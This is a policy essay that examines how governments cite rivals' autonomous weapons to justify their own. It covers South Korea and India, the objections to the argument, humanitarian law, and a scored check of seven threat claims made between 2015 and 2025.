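The security dilemma is unusually visible on the Korean border. When North Korean drones crossed it in December 2022, South Korea sent its own over the North the same day, and the United Nations Command found that both sides had broken the armistice. In November 2025 prosecutors charged the former president, Yoon Suk Yeol, over drone flights to Pyongyang in 2024, accusing him of trying to provoke the North to create a pretext for martial law. If they are right, he tried to increase the threat that South Korea had cited to justify acquiring drones.

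South Korea's limits are mostly promises about responsibility. At a 2024 summit on military AI that it hosted in Seoul, South Korea endorsed the principle that people remain responsible for what AI does in war, which leaves open whether a person must approve each attack. A stricter limit came from buyers of the Super aEgis II, a sentry gun made by the South Korean company DoDAAM. The company told the BBC in 2015 that the gun could originally fire by itself, and that buyers had asked for safeguards because they feared it would make a mistake. The gun then needed a person to unlock it before it could shoot.

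### India

In July 2022, India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, presented 75 military products that used AI and quoted Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world. Singh said India had no wish to rule the world, but had to develop AI so that no other country could think of ruling India. He used Putin's boast as a defensive argument, but named no rival or weapon.

India's rivals were China and Pakistan. Twenty Indian soldiers died in a clash with Chinese troops in the Himalayas in June 2020, and the following January the Indian army showed a swarm of 75 drones carrying out mock attacks at its annual parade. Pakistan became the main example after the fighting of May 2025. Colonel Sofiya Qureshi, speaking for the army, said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places along the border in one night, perhaps to test India's air defences. Pakistan denied it. Early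 examination of the wreckage suggested that the drones were Songars, a Turkish armed model that an operator controls from the ground.

Indian officers also used the episode to make a case about China. That July, Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, the army's deputy chief, said China had given Pakistan live information on Indian movements during the fighting and was treating the conflict as a laboratory for its weapons. Kempkey and colleagues note that opposing great powers now back India and Pakistan for the first time. Indian planners can therefore treat a Pakistani weapon as evidence about China, much as Russian officials treat a Ukrainian drone as evidence about NATO.

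The same month General Anil Chauhan, then India's most senior officer, told a conference that a country could not win today's wars with yesterday's weapons. He wanted Indian industry to build drones and defences against them, because an enemy can study imported systems. He also said that Pakistan's drones had done no damage to military or civilian sites and that Indian forces had stopped most of them. If so, Indian air defence succeeded, which supports buying more jammers and guns at least as well as it supports buying attack drones, and provides very little evidence about autonomous ones. The army nonetheless announced a drone platoon for every infantry battalion.

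India was interested in weapons that find their own targets before the events of May 2025. Years earlier, it had bought Israel's radar-hunting Harpy, as had China and South Korea. The Harpy meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, but few people treated its purchase as a scandal, probably because a radar transmitter is a military object that can be identified by its signal.

India's limit on autonomous weapons is a testing standard. In 2024 its military adopted a framework for evaluating whether AI is trustworthy. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, the framework rests on principles similar to American and British ones, though each country is likely to apply them differently. A weapon that chose its own targets could pass India's tests if it did so reliably.

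### The six cases side by side

In the table, a claim about "drones met" is one about drones that crossed the border without evidence that they chose their own targets.

| State | Rival | Main claims | Policy supported | Limit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Russia, China | Fewer limits; forecast | Over £5 billion for autonomous systems | "Context-appropriate human involvement" |
| France | An unnamed state or terrorist group | Forecast | Research on autonomy; €2 billion for defence AI | No fully autonomous weapons, narrowly defined |
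| Japan | Mainly China | Forecast; offset for numbers | Coastal defence with massed drones | No lethal weapons without human involvement |
| Ukraine | Russia | Present threat; offset for jamming and numbers | Drones that finish an attack alone | A ban on fully independent weapons in 2023, apparently not kept everywhere |
| South Korea | North Korea | Drones met; forecast; offset for numbers | Staged move towards autonomous systems | People remain responsible |
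| India | Pakistan, China | Drones met; forecast | A drone platoon in every infantry battalion | Tests of reliability, but no ban |

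## The case against the argument

Critics of the adversary argument can accept that a rival has every weapon that officials attribute to it and still dispute that a state must build the same weapons.

### Matching a weapon or countering it

A state can respond to a rival's weapon by building the same kind or by finding a way to counter it. Armies answered the tank with mines and anti-tank missiles as well as with more tanks. Officials who treat a rival's drones as reason enough to build their own overlook this choice, and defence analysts sometimes do too. Freymann (2025), in *The Arsenal of Democracy*, urges the United States to invest in drones "to compete with China's mass production". Yet Freymann thinks the fastest way for the United States to lose is through its fragile networks for finding targets and moving supplies, and extra attack drones would do little to fix those.

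A hypothetical attack on an air base shows how much the answers differ. Suppose 80 small drones that need no operator after launch attack a base where 40 aircraft are parked in the open. Two drones target each aircraft, and each drone has a 50% chance of disabling its target. Each aircraft then has a 25% chance of surviving, so the base loses about 30. The table compares what the commander could have prepared and shows the result if the attacker sends twice as many drones.

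| Preparation | Assumed effect | Lost to 80 drones | Lost to 160 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 30 | 38 |
| Jamming radio links | None, since the drones do not use them | 30 | 38 |
| Jamming satellite navigation | A quarter of the drones miss the base | 25 | 35 |
| Guns and interceptor drones | They stop up to 60 drones | 10 | 33 |
| Concrete shelters for 30 aircraft | Only 10 aircraft remain exposed | 10 | 10 |
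| An attack swarm of its own | None, unless it strikes first | 30 | 38 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Guns and interceptors work well until the attacker sends more drones than they can stop. Shelters limit the loss no matter how many drones come, unless the attacker uses a missile heavy enough to break the concrete. China seems to have reasoned this way about its airfields. Thomas Shugart and Timothy Walton of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that China had more than doubled its hardened shelters since the early 2010s, to over 800.

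The commander's own attack swarm protects the aircraft only if it finds and destroys the enemy's drones before they take off. On 1 June 2025 Ukrainian agents launched 117 drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed around 10. Russia already had plenty of attack drones, but they did not help protect the aircraft.

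Defence ministries have a good argument that interceptors may need to be autonomous. If the 80 drones come into view 3 kilometres away and fly at 30 metres a second, they arrive in 100 seconds. To stop 60 of them, the defenders must hit one every 1.7 seconds. Nobody can approve each shot at that rate, so the guns would probably have to choose their own targets. A state that takes the swarm seriously may therefore need autonomous weapons, but these would be short-range defences against drones, a much smaller programme than a swarm that hunts for vehicles.

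A ministry could also argue that a purely defensive force lets the enemy choose when to attack and try again, whereas fear of retaliation might prevent the attack. This is a fair argument for being able to retaliate, but it doesn't show that the weapons used must be autonomous, because ordinary missiles also deter.

The objection is weak against offset claims. American drones near Taiwan would counter Chinese ships instead of matching Chinese drones, so Hicks had already made the choice critics ask for.

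### An elastic term

Bächle and Bareis, who argue that governments respond partly to imagined weapons, studied the two largest military powers, the United States and China, in 2022. They collected the papers that both governments submitted to the CCW talks, along with strategies, directives and guidelines that the two had published since 2011. They searched these documents for "sociotechnical imaginaries", Sheila Jasanoff's term for visions of a desirable future that a society shares and acts out in public.

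They interpreted and compared wording, and did not examine any weapons or count anything. Neither reads Chinese, so they used only Chinese papers with a suitable translation. They thought this fitted their question, since the translated papers are the ones Beijing addresses to foreigners.

Researchers found that each government presented autonomous weapons as part of a story about itself. American officials described the United States as a leading power that had to restore its eroding technological edge. Chinese officials described China as a country that had caught up and would never seek hegemony. The American position also changed with the audience. In Geneva, American diplomats stressed that the weapons might spare civilians, while Pentagon strategists wrote for readers at home about gaining an advantage over competitors.

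The American government also defined the term much more broadly than the Chinese government did. Bächle and Bareis think the American threshold is too low because it includes Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended warships against missiles since the 1980s. They point out that, by its own definition, the United States already had the weapons it said it lacked. They think the Chinese threshold is so high that it describes something close to science fiction. A treaty based on the American definition would be hard to agree on because it would have to cover weapons that have been accepted for decades, while one based on the Chinese definition would cover almost nothing. Either way, both countries could continue their programmes.

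Some of Bächle and Bareis's evidence is weak. They interpret the Congressional Research Service's switch from "adversaries" to "competitors" as a carefully planned hardening of the official line, though the service chose the wording itself. They also say that the United States lowered its standard of human control in 2022, but the passage they cite only explains a phrase the Pentagon had used since 2012. Their analysis of the definitions does not depend on this evidence and is stronger.

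The Pentagon could reply that a broad definition makes its rules stricter, since a weapon that counts as autonomous generally needs extra approval. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised defensive guns such as Phalanx, but the reply is sound for a directive meant to decide which weapons get closer review. The same defense does not apply to China, whose diplomats wrote their definition for a treaty.

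A minister who says a rival has "autonomous weapons" may be right, but tells the public very little unless the minister also says what the weapons do without a person, against what kind of target and where.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of an AI race from the dangers of describing AI as a race. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict could become more likely. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who helped draft Directive 3000.09, made a similar case in *Killer Apps* (2019). He thought a country had less to fear from falling behind than from a general rush to field unsafe systems.

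The objection is that the argument reinforces itself. Officials in one country announce a race, and officials in the other treat the announcement as evidence of hostile plans. People there who want to go faster then win arguments, and the first country can point to the result. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives an example. In 2025 the Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan by declaring a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, and a Chinese participant told her that the opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, and it concerns AI in general rather than autonomous weapons, but it illustrates the mechanism.

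In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines the belief that a country must give up safety regulation to win the race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts national security as the goal and argues that this belief serves it only if three things are true: a lead gained by going faster will last, regulation slows innovation a great deal, and speed adds more to security than regulation does.

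Abiri disputes the idea of a lasting lead by citing the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems, which shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Much of the research he cites on whether rules slow innovation is about environmental regulation and may not apply to weapons testing. He also writes mainly about civilian AI, and a narrow gap between chatbots is weak evidence about drones. But Work conceded in 2015 that an American lead in military technology might not last either. If rivals can copy an advance quickly, a state that skipped tests to get it will lose the lead and still have a badly tested weapon.

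Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026, with its board for removing barriers such as testing, comes close to what Abiri describes. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that this kind of haste may put the United States at a disadvantage, because an enemy can exploit the flaws of an unreliable system. They also deny that an arms race forces anyone to abandon safety limits. The engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. His limit was for power stations, not weapons, but he proposed it while the United States was competing with the Soviet Union in the Cold War.

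The most direct reply is that the race comes from the rivals' aims, not from what anyone calls it. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, traces the technological competition to incompatible American and Chinese preferences about how the world should be organised. It expects agreements to do little to restrain the rivalry and to hurt the United States more than China, because in its view China accepts the benefits of trade agreements but avoids the obligations. That record concerns trade, and China might behave better or worse under an arms treaty. Even with opposed aims, states can also compete in better or worse ways.

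Some arms races have mattered a great deal. A commentary for the Australian Lowy Institute points out that the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb first. The commentary is less definite about whether coming second or even fourth mattered as much in the Cold War. Autonomous drones look more like the Cold War case, because they are cheap and many countries can make them, though a state already at war could not safely wait as long.

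China is a difficult case for the critics. Its officials deny taking part in any AI arms race, but its latest five-year plan promotes unmanned and intelligent warfare. A military can therefore develop these capabilities without talking about a race, and the PLA would probably not stop if American officials dropped that language.

Scharre now doubts that "arms race" is the right term. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that AI takes up only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget, and he described the two countries as competing to adopt the technology. He still worries that competition could push armed forces to hand control of their drones to machines. This seems the most defensible form of the objection, because even if spending is not spiralling, a commander who believes that the other side has removed its operators has a reason to remove his own.

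### Programmes that find a rival afterwards

A ministry, an armed service or a company may also want a programme for its own reasons and name the rival later. Hicks and Sherman's account of Replicator suggests this possibility, because the Pentagon decided on one big bet before it chose drones. The historian Lawrence Freedman, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), shows how domestic pressures can lock states into a competition as much as need does. In the 1950s the US Air Force and the US Army each developed a medium-range missile, Thor and Jupiter, against the same Soviet threat. That threat can explain why the United States wanted such a missile, but not why it built two without also considering the rivalry between the services.

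Companies gain from the argument as well. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Sacks told Transformer about Washington. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, but Wang gave that testimony in July 2023, so it cannot have led to the deal.

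Transformer also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a crash programme to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Some programmes can also continue after their original justification no longer applies. The political scientist Marijn Hoijtink observes in *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025) that armed forces increasingly present new technology as an experiment, and that a failed experiment counts as a lesson for the next one. If no result can count against a programme, its supporters have little need to cite the threat that first justified it.

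A ministry's best answer is that a self-interested claim can still be true. China does have the world's largest navy, even if a drone maker profits from saying so. Domestic interests can also work against uncrewed systems. Hicks thought the American services were neglecting them, presumably because they preferred the ships and aircraft they already had. The sums are also modest. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, but at $1.8 billion it was still about 0.2 per cent of the whole defence request.

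An investigator could start with dates to tell whether a state is responding to a threat or using it as an excuse. A threat cannot have caused a programme that was already under way, as Russia's was before Ukraine had explosive boats. But dates can mislead, because intelligence may stay secret for years before a minister mentions it, and sensible planners start before a threat arrives. The first internal request for the weapon is therefore better evidence than the speech that announced it. The evidence on Replicator is mixed, since both the Pacific commanders' request and the adviser's plan for wider reform led to it.

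It also matters whether the weapon would help counter the threat. India's case for putting drones in every infantry battalion was weak on this point.

The strongest evidence against the argument comes from how governments act when the threat shrinks. The United States built the atomic bomb partly for fear that Germany would build one first. In late 1944 American investigators in Europe found that the German programme was far behind. The American project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left it for that reason. By then the US government had other uses for the bomb, and critics suspect that governments now also want autonomous weapons for reasons other than their rivals' programmes.

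### States that want a treaty

Many governments want to limit autonomous weapons instead of matching their rivals'. By November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, by the campaign's own count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In 2018, 26 states wanted a ban, but the figures are not quite comparable, since a binding instrument could regulate some of the weapons without banning them all. Ahead of the November 2026 review conference in Geneva, seven states proposed opening negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026): Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

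The campaigners' central objection is moral. They think it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person based on sensor data, whoever launches it. They call this "digital dehumanisation". On this view, a rival's autonomous weapons give a state reason to want a rule on such weapons but cannot justify building its own.

Campaigners and defence ministries both predict that these weapons will soon be common. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in Geneva, and an American general could say the same to argue for a larger drone budget. Campaigners conclude that states must agree on rules before the weapons spread too far to control. They say there is still time, because drones that strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but not yet on a wide scale.

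Some of the 98 states reject only part of the adversary argument. A government can believe that one-sided restraint would be dangerous and support a treaty for that reason. Such a government disputes only step 4, the claim that no reliable agreement could limit both sides.

Defence ministries can reply that restraint is easy for countries that nobody is threatening to invade. This is largely true of New Zealand and Panama, but less so of Belgium, a NATO member that would have to help defend its allies against the Russian attack that British planners cite. Ukraine and Taiwan would give up much more by waiting for a treaty, and the ministries would be right to object to a proposal that ignored this.

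### When a rival breaks the rules

When officials say that rivals will use autonomous weapons without limits, listeners may conclude that their own side can then drop its limits too. The law of war does not allow this for the basic rules that protect civilians. The Ukrainian Red Cross's *The Principle of Non-Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), from a country under daily attack, cites the two main texts. Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions of 1949 requires states to respect them "in all circumstances". Under Rule 140 of the ICRC's study of customary law, which binds states through their general practice, the duty "does not depend on reciprocity".

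If one country seriously breaks a treaty, such as a trade agreement, the other can usually suspend its own obligations under it. The Vienna Convention of 1969, which governs treaties in general, makes an exception for rules in humanitarian treaties that protect people, because the people who would suffer did not break the treaty. The ban on bombing a market, for example, protects shoppers, who are not responsible for their government's crimes.

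The ICRC's study of customary humanitarian law is not a treaty, and the American government criticised its methods in 2006. But *Assessing the authority of the ICRC Customary IHL Study* (2022) traced how governments and courts cite the study and found that they increasingly treat it as highly authoritative. The first rule in Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* is the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, which hardly any state disputes.

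States once relied on reprisals, deliberately breaking a rule to make an enemy stop breaking it. According to the ICRC, two states at war are already using force against each other, so the only stronger response left is a further violation, which harms new victims. The ICRC accepts that the fear of reprisals may help to keep armies within the law. The law also still leaves some room for reciprocity. A 1977 protocol forbids reprisals against civilians, but the United States and India have not joined it, and Britain joined with a reservation that keeps a narrow right to respond to serious and deliberate attacks on its own civilians.

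Suppose an enemy's drones attack an air base and dive on anything that moves, including ambulances. The base's commander may shoot them down, destroy their launchers and send autonomous drones against the enemy's parked aircraft, because no general rule of law bans autonomous weapons. But the commander may not set those drones to attack every vehicle in an enemy town.

Defence ministries seldom claim that a rival's conduct exempts them from the law, and the American and British governments both say that their weapons must comply with it. A rival's conduct can weaken only the limits that governments have set for themselves. A requirement that a person approve each target, or that senior officials review each new weapon, is usually policy rather than law, so a minister can drop it as soon as a rival does.

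## How accurate the threat claims were

A minister who drops a limit on autonomous weapons because of a rival relies on someone's claims about the rival's weapons. Some of these claims are now old enough to check. The seven tested here date from 2015 to 2025 and come from American, British, Russian and Ukrainian officials and a panel of UN investigators. They are well-known claims, not a random sample, so they can't show how often threat claims are generally accurate.

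### Four questions for each claim

1. Did the weapon exist, or did it appear when the speaker forecast that it would?
2. Did it select and attack targets without a person?
3. Did the rival field it in the numbers, and by the date, that the speaker implied?
4. Did the rival intend what the speaker said it intended?

A threat claim should be judged on the speaker's own words, because reporters and later speakers tend to drop qualifications. An unproven claim is not necessarily wrong, since an official may have seen secret evidence, and a weapon that no outsider has examined may still do what its maker says. A claim should also be judged only on what it asserts. An official who says that a rival is developing a weapon can be right even if the rival's engineers fail completely.

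### The Russian robot unit

In December 2015, Work quoted a remark by Russia's General Gerasimov that "a fully roboticized unit" might soon exist. The remark was older than Work suggested. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, found it in an article from 2013. Gerasimov did not say which country would create the unit. He then asked how Russia should fight a robotised enemy and what robots it needed itself. Work treated the passage as a sign of Russian ambition, but it was at least as much about Russian fear of other countries' robots.

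Russia did want robots, though. Its best-known one, the Uran-9, is a remote-controlled vehicle like a small tank, with a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun, anti-tank missiles and flamethrowers. The army tried it in Syria. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* summarises the results that A.P. Anisimov, a researcher at a Defence Ministry institute, presented at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018. Among low buildings, operators could control the vehicle from only 300 to 500 metres away. They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for up to an hour and a half. The cannon fired late six times and failed completely once. The gun and sights weren't stabilised, so the vehicle had to stop to shoot.

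Anisimov concluded that Russian combat robots of this type could not yet do their job in ordinary battle. His account is strong evidence because a ministry's own researcher has little reason to make its equipment look worse than it is. Russia still accepted the Uran-9 into service in January 2019, according to Military Periscope (2019).

Reports conflict on what happened to the Uran-9 next. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026) found that it had disappeared from view after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia's growing combat ground robot fleet* (2026), which covers a study by the Kyiv think tank StateWatch, also reports that nobody has seen it at the front. UNITED24 Media's *Russia floods front lines in Ukraine with 20 types of ground robots* cites the same study but lists the Uran-9 among the systems now in use. Its absence is more likely,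 since drones film the front constantly and a vehicle of that size would be hard to miss.

Russia now has many ground robots, but they are simpler machines that people steer. StateWatch counted 32 models by April 2026 and confirmed that at least 20 had been used in combat. The most common, the Kurier, is a tracked carrier with a control range of 3 to 10 kilometres. According to an internal Russian document obtained by Ukrainska Pravda, the average robot covers 3 kilometres a week, which suggests that most of them carry supplies behind the front. After most Russian units lost access to Starlink in February 2026, crews went back to radio control, and in a few cases a soldier rode on the robot and drove it.

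Work described a Russian unit expected in "the near future", but eleven years later Russia has no known unit of that kind. The first known assault by robots without infantry seems to have been Ukrainian, near Kharkiv in December 2024, and people controlled the robots.

Similarly, in June 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence offered Russia's Okhotnik jet drone as proof that the threat belonged to "the here and now", although the drone was still a prototype. Its first known appearance over the battlefield was in October 2024, when a Russian fighter shot it down over eastern Ukraine, apparently because its operators had lost control of it. If so, the Okhotnik was a poor example of an autonomous weapon, which is supposed to keep operating without a link to its operators.

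### Two sentences about Libya

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) was investigating breaches of an arms embargo and mentioned autonomy only in passing. In paragraph 63 of its 548-page report, the panel wrote that retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

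Neither sentence makes clear who chose the targets. "Remotely engaged" would normally mean that a person was at the controls. The remark about programming describes what the weapons could do, and an operator with a working link might still have picked each target. The panel cited no source for either sentence, although a note earlier in the passage lists confidential military sources and social media commentary among the panel's material. The panel also did not mention any deaths from the Kargu-2, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out at the time.

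Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* notes that the investigators worked mostly from a distance because of the fighting and the pandemic. It argues that they could hardly have known the drones were flying without an operator, because they had no equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals.

Turkish military sources gave a more specific account in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021). They said Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times, but that the drones only navigated to the area on their own and operators decided on each strike. Turkey had an incentive to say this because it was already being criticized for breaking the embargo. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied that the drone had attacked on its own,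 but added that Turkey had the technology to give it that ability.

The EurAsian Times reported that the UN had alleged an attack without "human control", a phrase that does not appear in paragraph 63 of the UN panel's report. The claim became stronger when it was repeated, though the panel had no weapons programme to justify. This example shows that a weak claim about autonomous weapons can spread without any ministry inflating a threat.

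### A drone with no radio

Russian companies' claims about what Russian drones can do have been unreliable. In 2021 the manufacturer Kronshtadt described an uncrewed combat aircraft, the Grom, that would direct a swarm of up to ten smaller drones. CSIS found no public evidence that such a swarm had ever been fielded, and Ukrainian soldiers its researchers asked could not confirm one. By August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

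The drones Russia uses in large numbers leave the choice of target to a person. The Lancet, a loitering munition made by ZALA, has an AI feature that an operator said "takes over and does the job" in the last stage of an attack. When ZALA credited a Lancet with hitting a fast Ukrainian sea drone, Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had probably steered the Lancet to the end. The Molniya, a cheap foam and plywood drone, follows a target its operator has marked, even if the link to the operator then fails. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets in September 2025.

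The exception is the V2U, which Ukrainian military intelligence described in June 2025 as a drone that finds its own targets. The Ukrainians had recovered drones to examine, so their evidence was much better than Work's or the UN panel's. They found a small Nvidia computer inside running YOLOv5, a widely available program that detects objects in camera images.

The computer alone doesn't prove the claim, since a drone can also use a camera and a fast chip to navigate without satellites. The best evidence is a change in the drones that the Ukrainians recovered in 2025. Those from June and July still had modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have been in contact with them. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of communication, so nobody could choose a target for them once they were in the air. Their software searches for vehicles and people. CSIS concluded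 that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

The best-known incident is weaker evidence than it seems. In May 2025, according to a Ukrainian report that CSIS cites, seven V2Us left their planned route when they came across a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. CSIS interprets this as the drones deciding as a group. But if drones recovered a month later still had modems, these seven probably did too, and an operator might have redirected them. CSIS is more careful about the markings on the drones' wings, saying that they may let the drones recognise one another but that this cannot be confirmed.

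Ukraine's claim about what the drone could do was therefore probably right when Kyiv first made it, and the evidence has become stronger since. CSIS also finds that Russia has kept using the V2U even though the drone has killed or injured civilians. That finding is better evidence than anything the British ministry cited in 2022 for the claim that Russia accepts fewer limits.

### Whether China leads

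Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, made the most careful of the seven claims. In November 2019 he said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including lethal strikes, according to the Pentagon's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. In a separate sentence he said that the Chinese government was already exporting advanced military drones to the Middle East. Defense One combined the two statements in its headline, "SecDef: China Is Exporting Killer Robots to the Mideast".

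Esper seems to have chosen his words deliberately. Breaking Defense noted that he stressed "advertised", and in a later speech published by the Department of Defense he again attributed the ability to the sellers, saying "they claim". He may have been thinking of the Blowfish A2, a small armed helicopter drone from the Chinese company Ziyan. Gregory Allen of CNAS, a Washington think tank, had reported that February that Ziyan advertised the drone as able to carry out combat missions autonomously.

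Esper was right about how the drones were advertised, but the advertising is weak evidence of what they could do. No outside test of the Blowfish's autonomy seems to have been published, and Kronshtadt's record shows that a manufacturer can advertise far more than its product delivers.

Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, went much further. In October 2021 he told the *Financial Times* that the United States had no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years, and that it was "already a done deal". He was speaking mainly of AI and cyber capabilities. Nobody can check his forecast until about 2036 at the earliest, but his claim that the outcome was already settled in 2021 can be compared with what Chinese specialists were writing that year.

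*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviews 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using it. Twenty of those were by people in the armed forces or their academies, and 16 by engineers and researchers in the defence industry. Many of the writers thought China was still behind the United States. They worried about weak data collection, inadequate sensors, loose testing standards, and networks that an enemy might jam or hack.

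The Chinese experts also worried about handing decisions to unreliable AI, and many warned that it might start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on their own side. These warnings, like the PLA textbook that Mayer studied, count against Work's guess about authoritarian governments. They also count against Coffman's claim that China aims to replace people with AI, at least as a description of what Chinese specialists want.

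Bresnick sets out most of the study's limits himself. The writers he studied may not have known about secret programmes, and censors may have removed some articles. He also counted a recommendation that China develop something as evidence that China lacked it. That is a reasonable way to read writers who risk their careers by criticising the army openly, but it probably makes China look weaker than a plain count of complaints would. Experts in any country also have a reason to say that their army is behind, because it helps them get funding.

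More recent evidence shows China advancing quickly, though American analysts still rank it second. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of public requests for proposals that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. It finds the PLA seeking AI for every domain of war, including software to advise commanders, improve sensors and combine data from different sources. The requests show what the PLA wants, and they are some evidence that it doesn't yet have it. They concern finding targets and commanding forces more than weapons that attack on their own, because the researchers chose to examine that field.

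In its December 2025 annual report on China's military, the Pentagon judged that Beijing had been catching up in generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). The Pentagon also thought China was still developing the concepts and capabilities needed for intelligentised warfare, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. The judgment that China was still catching up in 2025 is inconsistent with the claim that it had already won in 2021.

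China was not necessarily weak in every kind of autonomous system. Esper also said in 2019 that Beijing was investing in cheap, long-range uncrewed submarines, and in September 2025 the PLA paraded two types of very large uncrewed submarine through Beijing. The parade showed that the vehicles had been built, but not whether they would attack without orders.

### Claims about American systems

On the night of 5 January 2018, 13 home-made drones attacked Russia's air and naval bases in Syria. That October, Russian deputy defence minister Alexander Fomin blamed the United States at a security forum in Beijing. He said that one crew had controlled all 13 drones, and that when Russian jamming interfered, an American Poseidon patrol aircraft had taken manual control.

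The drones were real. Russian forces captured several, which were crude and had small petrol engines, and displayed the wreckage. The Russian Defence Ministry had said in January that the drones flew to preset satellite coordinates, so by its own account they did not choose targets. Fomin's only evidence of an American role was the aircraft's presence over the Mediterranean, and the Pentagon denied any involvement. He was describing remote control, but a listener could easily think he meant an American drone swarm that adapts to jamming.

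Chinese claims about American autonomous weapons are usually easier to check, because Chinese writers tend to quote published American plans. Some Chinese commentators dismissed Replicator as a fantasy, and the result in August 2025 was closer to their view than to the Pentagon's target.

### The scores

| Claim | Did it exist? | Did it choose targets? | Numbers and date | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
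| Work, 2015: a robotic unit may come soon | No such Russian unit | No, people steer Russia's robots | Wrong | Partly misread |
| Fomin, 2018: an American aircraft guided 13 drones | Yes | No, by Russia's own account | Right about the number | No evidence of an American role |
| Esper, 2019: China sells drones "advertised" as autonomous | Yes | Unproven, and he did not say so | None claimed | Right |
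| UN Panel of Experts on Libya, 2021: autonomous Kargu-2s in combat | Yes | Unproven | Right that forces used it | Disputed |
| Chaillan, 2021: China has already won | No single weapon | Not claimed | Wrong for 2021, open for 2036 | Right that China wants to lead |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2022: Okhotnik is a threat "here and now" | As a prototype | Unproven | Wrong | Right that Russia wanted it |
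| Ukrainian intelligence, 2025: the V2U finds its own targets | Yes | Very likely | Right that Russia used it, numbers unknown | Right |

The speakers were most accurate about what rivals wanted and least accurate about how soon they would have it. Most described something real but exaggerated how ready or how autonomous it was, which listeners are least able to check. Only the Ukrainians, who had captured the weapon they described, could support a claim that it chose its own targets.

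### Bombers and missiles

American officials made the same mistake about dates when they forecast the Soviet threat in the 1950s. Historians can now compare those forecasts with the actual numbers.

In July 1955 American observers at an air show near Moscow counted 28 of the new Bison heavy bombers, probably because the Soviet air force had flown some of the same aircraft past twice. By 1956 American intelligence was forecasting up to 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960. Politicians spoke of a "bomber gap", and Congress added about $900 million to the Air Force budget. When U-2 spy planes first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956, they found far fewer Bisons than the forecast implied.

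Claims of a missile gap followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and American intelligence estimated in 1958 that Moscow could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the danger of falling behind.

| Soviet weapon | American estimate | Actual number |
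|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | Up to 800 by 1960 | Fewer than 200 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 500 by 1961 or 1962 | About four ready to launch in September 1961 |

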